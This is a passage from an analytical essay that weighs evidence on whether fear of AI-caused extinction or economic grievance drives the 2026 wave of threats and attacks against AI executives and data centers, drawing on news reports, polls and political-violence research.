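Opposition to data centers grew quickly in early 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March, the most recorded in any quarter. Fortune (2026), citing the same research, reported that the number of active opposition groups rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 at the end of March, across 49 states.

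Their complaints are mostly about local burdens. Roytburg reported that communities consistently cite utility bills, water, noise, property values and lost green space, which she described as less about existential risk than about "typical kitchen-table complaints". Heatmap Pro, a research service, reviewed public records and found water use among the top concerns in more than 40 percent of contested projects. If someone from this movement turns violent, a local burden is a more likely reason than fear of extinction, though the movement's complaints cannot establish any one person's motive.

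The movement is also overwhelmingly lawful. Its members go to hearings, lobby for moratoriums and vote. In a town of 12,000 people near St. Louis, voters removed every incumbent on the ballot after the council approved a data center, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In Michigan, voters raised data centers so often that William Lawrence made them a main part of his platform, and he won a Democratic congressional primary, OPB reported in *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). Such victories may help explain why hundreds of angry groups have produced so little violence.

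Some disputes have still become threatening. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes threats to officials and arrests at public meetings across the country. In Memphis, a meeting about a proposed pause on new data centers led to a fist fight at City Hall, and city leaders rejected the pause two weeks later (Gainor and Reiss, 2026, *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development*).

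Some of these threats may not come from opponents of data centers. On 3 August 2026 the city council of Marshall, Michigan, passed the one-year moratorium on new building that opponents wanted. Ten days later the police told council members that someone had made a credible death threat against them over the project. Tom's Hardware reported in *Officials nationwide face death threats and gunfire over AI data center projects* that it was unclear whether the sender supported or opposed data centers. In Salix, Iowa, the mayor said threats began in May, the month after the town annexed 900 acres of farmland for a site that Google was considering. The timing suggests that anger at the project motivated the threats, but does not prove it.

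### Threats against AI company staff

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and leading to security incidents (also published in Hindustan Times as *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, 2026). These cases are a useful test of the grievance explanation because displaced workers would have the most reason to blame people who work at AI companies.

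On 15 April, five days after the attack on Altman's home, a man got into Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and handed over an envelope for one of its executives. He said the executive was at risk of being killed and that he wanted to warn him, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026), an Italian summary of the Journal's report. The episode ended without force or an arrest. It is unclear whether he meant to threaten the executive or believed he was helping, and his views on jobs and extinction are not on record.

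Other people applied for jobs at AI companies, some possibly under false names, and then posted hateful messages and threatened executives and staff. One applicant alleged theft, which is a personal grievance rather than a complaint that AI is destroying jobs. An applicant who used a false name may never have wanted the job.

What the people in these cases said gives almost no support to either explanation. The only grievance any of them stated is the applicant's allegation of theft, which concerns neither mass unemployment nor local burdens. Il Post attributed the wider hostility mainly to the perception that AI threatens jobs, the environment and social stability, but that is a judgment about public opinion, not about the people who made the threats.

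Il Post also cited Liferaft, a company that monitors the web for corporate security teams, which found that threats against AI executives and data centers increased sevenfold between late February and May. Liferaft sells protection against such threats, and its figure combines two targets that attract different complaints. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not separate threats about jobs from those about water or extinction.

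### Online approval of the attack on Altman

Roytburg found that Instagram and TikTok comments on the attack on Altman's home were mostly supportive, and quoted four of them. One commenter said that Altman was "not scared enough", another called for a repeat, a third demanded the suspect's release, and the last welcomed "some good news". None of the four mentioned wealth, work or extinction.

Roytburg connected this approval with young people's poor job prospects and with the gap between Altman's promises of an easy future and the prices they pay now. The document police allegedly found on Moreno-Gama was about extinction, so people who cheered him for economic reasons would not have shared his apparent motive. Roytburg's explanation is plausible, but four comments chosen by a journalist cannot show why thousands of people approved, and some of the commenters may only have wanted to shock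 or amuse. Approval after an attack is also weak evidence of what caused it, although it might encourage the next attacker.

### Whether any attacker lost work to AI

Employment data give some support to the economic argument, but the evidence on young workers is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France, in *Generative AI* (2026), found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics (2026).

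Employers cited AI in more than 55,000 layoffs in the United States in 2025, over 12 times as many as two years earlier, according to figures Roytburg took from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. Hanna argued that companies use the threat of replacement as "leverage" over workers and cut staff to free up money for AI. Workers laid off for that reason may blame AI even if it doesn't take over their work. Executives' forecasts of mass unemployment could have a similar effect on people who still have jobs.

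No one has shown that a person who burned a robotaxi, attacked Altman's home or shot at Gibson's door had lost work to AI. Moreno-Gama had a part-time job, and it is not certain that the man egging Waymos in Denver is a rideshare driver. People can act on behalf of others or out of fear for the future, so the lack of a known laid-off attacker does not refute the economic explanation. But it does mean the explanation rests on the public mood rather than on anything known about the attackers' lives.

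The note on Gibson's doorstep is better evidence, but it is only three words long. The writer may have been angry about power bills or tax breaks, which are economic complaints, or about pollution and noise, which are environmental ones. The complaint could also have been about the unfairness of putting another industrial project in a neighborhood with lead in its soil. The note doesn't rule out a fear of extinction either, since someone who wanted to stop advanced AI would also want to stop the buildings where it is trained. But that is less likely given the target, because someone worried about extinction would have little reason to single out a councilman over a comparatively small project, days after a local zoning vote, while someone angry about the vote would have a reason. A local grievance is therefore the best available explanation of the shooting, but the evidence doesn't establish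 that the grievance was economic.

The second April incident near Altman's home is not good evidence for either side. Early on 12 April, two days after the firebombing, two people aged 23 and 25 allegedly fired a gun from a car near the house. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as a second attack on the home, but Quiroz-Gutierrez and Roytburg both reported that it was unclear whether the pair had targeted Altman. The police arrested them over a negligent discharge, an offense that does not require an intended target. Neither suspect is known to have said anything about AI.

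## What polls and research on political violence can settle

Most of the attackers left no explanation, so both sides of the argument cite public opinion as evidence. Polls can show how common fears of AI catastrophe and economic harm are, and research on political violence can show whether people with these fears are more likely to approve of an attack, but neither can identify an individual attacker's motive.

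### Which fears the public holds

General wariness of AI stopped rising before the recent attacks. In a June 2026 survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life (Pew Research Center, 2026). That share was 38 percent in December 2022, reached its current level by August 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. Growth in the number of worried people therefore cannot explain why someone attacked Altman's home in 2026 and not in 2023, though people who were already worried may have become more so.

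Worry about jobs has kept growing. In the same Pew poll, 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found that 70 percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent a year earlier. Among the youngest adults, born between 1997 and 2008, the share was 81 percent.

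Yet only 30 percent of employed people in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. Most workers who expect job losses evidently expect other people to lose their jobs. For most Americans, then, the economic grievance is a worry about where society is heading. In that respect it looks more like the fear of extinction than like the complaint of a Luddite whose employer had just cut his pay.

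Most respondents to the March poll also opposed building a data center in their community, by 65 percent to 24 percent. Among the opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The pollsters offered only those three reasons, so the answers cannot show how many people objected because of pollution, tax breaks or a fear of AI itself.

Estimates of how many people fear extinction vary much more, mainly because pollsters ask about it in different ways. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults on 3 April 2023 how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Between 2023 and September 2026, that share rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending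 humanity*.

That same month, Quinnipiac University's second *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* poll (2026) found 73 percent concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", 38 percent of them very concerned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported that a Politico poll also found that most Americans think AI could destroy humanity, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. The higher figures do not prove that fear jumped during 2026, because it is easier to agree that AI could potentially threaten survival than to worry that it will end the human race. The Quinnipiac poll also followed a run of news about rogue AI agents.

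Even the lower figures mean that tens of millions of Americans fear extinction, so Hanna was wrong to call them a "fringe" if she meant that they are rare. She may still be right that few of them think about it often, since someone who tells a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" may not think about the subject again for a year.

Separate polls cannot show whether fear of job loss or fear of human extinction is more common, because their samples, dates and wording differ. A poll that asks the same people about both is a better test. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March, 62 percent were concerned about the effect of technology on the job market. YouGov's write-up, *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, reported that 41 percent were concerned that a technology would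 end the human race. The gap was proportionally wider among the very concerned, at 30 percent for jobs and 14 percent for extinction. The questions were about technology in general, not AI, and each respondent saw only a random selection from the list of topics that included jobs.

In an older survey of 1,110 adults from late 2024, 36 percent were concerned that AI would end the human race, while 72 percent were not concerned about losing their jobs or hours to it, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. The two surveys' results are compatible because fewer people worry about extinction than about the job market in general, but more worry about extinction than about their own jobs.

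More people worry about misinformation, privacy and government surveillance than about jobs or extinction. In the YouGov survey of early 2026, 84 percent were concerned about misinformation, 83 percent about privacy and 76 percent about government surveillance. Distrust of the industry is about as widespread. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An argument that considers only jobs and extinction leaves out these complaints.

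### Whether fear goes with support for violence

*Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (Abrams, Global Network on Extremism and Technology, 2026) cites a study in *Terrorism and Political Violence* that found "a robust association between technological fear and support for political violence" among American adults. This is the most direct evidence that the two are correlated.

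A robust association persists when researchers change the details of their analysis, but it can still be small. It also doesn't show that fear leads people to approve of violence, because a third trait, such as isolation or distrust of institutions, might produce both. People may fear technology because it could take their jobs, watch them or kill them, so an association with "technological fear" in general fits the doom rhetoric and economic grievance explanations equally well.

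Fear of losing jobs to AI and fear of extinction may be hard to separate even in principle. Zilinsky and Zeitzoff, in *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, built a scale from attitudes to social media, attitudes to AI and concerns about modern life, and tested it on two samples of Americans. The three sets of attitudes reflected a single hostility to technology, which predicted support for "contentious actions" against technology companies. If both fears also reflect that hostility, a researcher who finds that either one predicts support for violence may have measured the general hostility instead.

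*Populism and Support for Political Violence in the United States*, a survey of more than 1,300 people, tested four possible links between populist attitudes and support for violence: economic grievance, distrust of political institutions, fear of social and demographic change, and a preference for undemocratic rule. It identified only the last two as links. The survey was not about AI, but it is a reason not to assume that people who approve of violence usually do so because of economic grievance.

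Far more people say political violence can be justified than say they would commit it. Pear, in *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, analyzed a 2022 survey of 8,620 adults by researchers at the University of California, Davis. Between about a quarter and a half of Republicans and Democrats, depending on their party and how strongly they identified with it, thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political aims. Fewer than 3 percent were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone themselves. Approval was also lower when the question was simpler. Maese and Ritter, in *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.*, reported that 16 percent said "sometimes" when Gallup asked whether it is ever acceptable to use violence for a political goal, with young adults the most likely to say so.

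Some of that apparent support probably comes from flaws in the surveys. Sean Westwood and colleagues argued in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) that vague hypothetical questions and inattentive respondents inflate the totals. Very few people sincerely endorse violence, so even a small number who answer at random can add a lot to the count. They also found that the same flaws exaggerate the links between support for violence and other traits, so any correlation with fear of technology calls for caution.

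Support for political violence and willingness to commit physical harm both fell across the ideological spectrum before the November 2026 midterm elections, according to a survey described in *Support for political violence drops across the board* (Dolan, 2026). Meanwhile, liberals had become much more worried about extinction, and Americans generally had become more worried about jobs. Support for violence depends on many things besides AI, party politics above all, so the decline does not rule out an effect on a few people, but it makes it hard to argue that either fear is turning the public toward violence.

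### Why a common belief is weak evidence of a cause

A widely shared belief can explain little about who becomes violent. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States fear extinction from AI, and that five of them attack someone. That is one attacker for every 27 million fearful adults, so anyone who tried to predict the next attacker from this belief alone would be wrong almost every time.

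About half the public fears extinction from AI, so about half of attackers would too, even if the fear had no effect on violence. Finding that three out of five attackers had this fear would therefore be almost no evidence that it caused the attacks. The fear would begin to look like a cause only if it were clearly more common among attackers than among the public.

Even then, five cases are very few. If half of adults fear extinction and four of the five did, the rate of attacks among fearful people would be four times the rate among everyone else, but a result at least that lopsided would happen by chance almost one time in five. If all five did, the chance would be about 1 in 32. These odds depend heavily on how common the fear is. If 73 percent of adults fear extinction, as Quinnipiac's wording suggests, five out of five would happen by chance about a fifth of the time.

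The same test applies to the economic explanation. Seventy percent of Americans expect AI to reduce job opportunities, so about the same share of attackers would probably expect it too, even if none of them attacked anyone over work. A complaint about jobs in an attacker's old posts is therefore weak evidence of motive.

Intense fear is a better clue because it is rarer. Only 14 percent of people in YouGov's survey were very concerned that a technology would end the human race. If attackers were typical of the public, a group of five would include fewer than one such person on average, so finding three would be striking. But people with an intense fear may also differ from the public in other ways, such as mental illness or loneliness, and a fair comparison would have to account for those.

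None of this rules out either belief as a cause of attacks. Drinking causes car crashes even though most drunk drivers get home safely. Warnings about AI could likewise make a tiny risk of violence ten times larger, and nearly everyone who hears them would still be peaceful. To find out, researchers would need records of what a large number of attackers believed, and they don't have them. Lubrano (2026) wrote in *A Silent Escalation* that nobody has yet built a comprehensive global database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases often misclassify them. For example, researchers have frequently listed Kaczynski as an environmentalist.

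Until such records exist, an attacker's stated reason, like the one in the document allegedly found on Moreno-Gama, is much better evidence of his motive than the fact that he held a belief.

### Grievances that overlap

Both leading academic accounts of anti-technology violence reject the choice between fear of extinction and economic grievance. Lubrano argues that anti-technology extremists see technology as a threat to material, ontological and existential security. Material threats include lost work, exploitation and inequality. Ontological threats concern what it means to be human, and include alienation and the loss of identity or control over one's life. Existential threats concern the survival of humanity, nature or civilization. He thinks AI has become a focus for these extremists partly because it bears on all three kinds of security.

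Veilleux-Lepage (2026), in *Beyond Misuse*, builds on this. He is a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, and he sorts the grievances that AI creates into three domains:

- **The economic order**, which includes lost jobs, concentrated wealth and the environmental burden on places that never agreed to host the industry.
- **State and institutional power**, which includes surveillance, the military use of AI, and the failure of governments to control it. He puts the risk to civilization here, as a danger that existing institutions seem unable to handle.
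- **The social and personal fabric**, which includes the erosion of communities and identities, and direct injuries that AI does to a person or someone close to them.

He therefore counts fear of extinction as one grievance among several, alongside complaints about government and the technology. He treats the attack on Altman's home and the shooting at Gibson's as signs of the same pattern, although one suspect wrote about extinction and the other left a note about data centers.

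He argues that an "accountability gap" connects the domains. AI spreads a decision across so many people and systems that nobody clearly made it. A worker loses a job to an automated system, but no executive chose that worker. An algorithm denies someone's benefits claim, but its designers finished their work months earlier and had never heard of the claimant. People rarely turn to violence without someone to blame, so he expects the anger to move to whoever or whatever is visible, such as a chief executive, a councilman or a power substation.

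This plausibly explains why a crowd might burn a robotaxi, the most visible piece of AI on many streets. It fits the Gibson shooting less well, because opponents of the data center already knew whom to hold responsible. It is also unclear whether fear of extinction requires the gap, because the heads of the companies building advanced AI are famous.

Veilleux-Lepage says that comparable grievances have escalated when people perceived a tangible harm and believed they had no lawful way to fix it. He does not claim that grievance alone is enough to produce violence, which would be hard to reconcile with how few aggrieved people attack anyone. The second condition, the belief that there is no lawful remedy, has some support. Dolan's *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (2026) describes research in which intense anger fueled support for undemocratic practices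 only among people who felt that politicians did not listen to them.

But those conditions are common too. In a March Quinnipiac poll, three-quarters of Americans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Many of them presumably feel ignored, and almost all of them are peaceful. His conditions narrow the field from most of the country to perhaps tens of millions of people, but they don't explain why a particular person attacks.

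He acknowledges that he draws on history, other social movements and early cases, does not test his claims against a representative dataset, and does not try to predict how often violence will happen. His list of likely targets includes executives, researchers, local politicians, cloud facilities and laboratories. With so many possible grievances and targets, nearly any attack connected with AI would fit the framework, so a new case that fits does little to confirm it. The framework is more useful as a list of motives for investigators to check than as an explanation of any one attack.

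Research on political violence allows for mixed motives, which the public argument usually doesn't. Lubrano reported that Moreno-Gama had talked on a podcast about "Luigi'ing" chief executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. That killing had nothing to do with fears of human extinction. If the report is right, Moreno-Gama may have chosen his target out of fear of AI while following the example of an attack on a different industry.

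Rhetoric can also make an economic grievance more dangerous. Experts interviewed for *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) said that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create desperation. Such talk usually comes from people selling the technology and need not mention extinction.

### Movements that already opposed technology

Some anti-technology violence comes from movements older than both the extinction debate and the data center boom. Abrams distinguishes ideologies whose whole aim is technological, such as destroying industrial society or AI itself, from extremist movements that have another goal but adopt complaints about technology.

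A recent arrest in Rome is an example of opposition to technology as a motive. In the spring of 2026, Italian authorities detained an anarcho-primitivist, someone who wants to undo industrial civilization, for allegedly planning terrorist acts influenced by Kaczynski. The suspect allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers, according to Lubrano. Kaczynski objected to the entire industrial system, so someone can adopt his objections without having lost a job or believing a forecast about superhuman AI.

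The German group Vulkangruppe seems to draw more on an older ideology. It sabotaged Tesla in 2024 and burned power cables in Berlin early in 2026, which left thousands of people without electricity. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* attributes the Tesla attack to opposition to Elon Musk, whom the group called a "techno-fascist". That complaint is about political power, even though the target was a technology company. The same article argues that AI is now producing a worldview that can drive violence without an older ideology behind it. The Altman case may be an early example, but one defendant whose state of mind is disputed is weak evidence of a new form of extremism.

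These movements also complicate the claim that extinction warnings brought apocalyptic thinking into the opposition to technology. ICCT, a counter-terrorism research center in The Hague, describes an apocalyptic outlook across the anarchist, ecological and eco-fascist strands of anti-technology extremism in its summary of Lubrano's book *Stop the Machines*. Insurrectionary anarchists see the catastrophe as a high-tech "prison-society" and believe the war over it has already begun. Neither softer language from AI researchers nor a guarantee that nobody will lose a job would be likely to change their minds.
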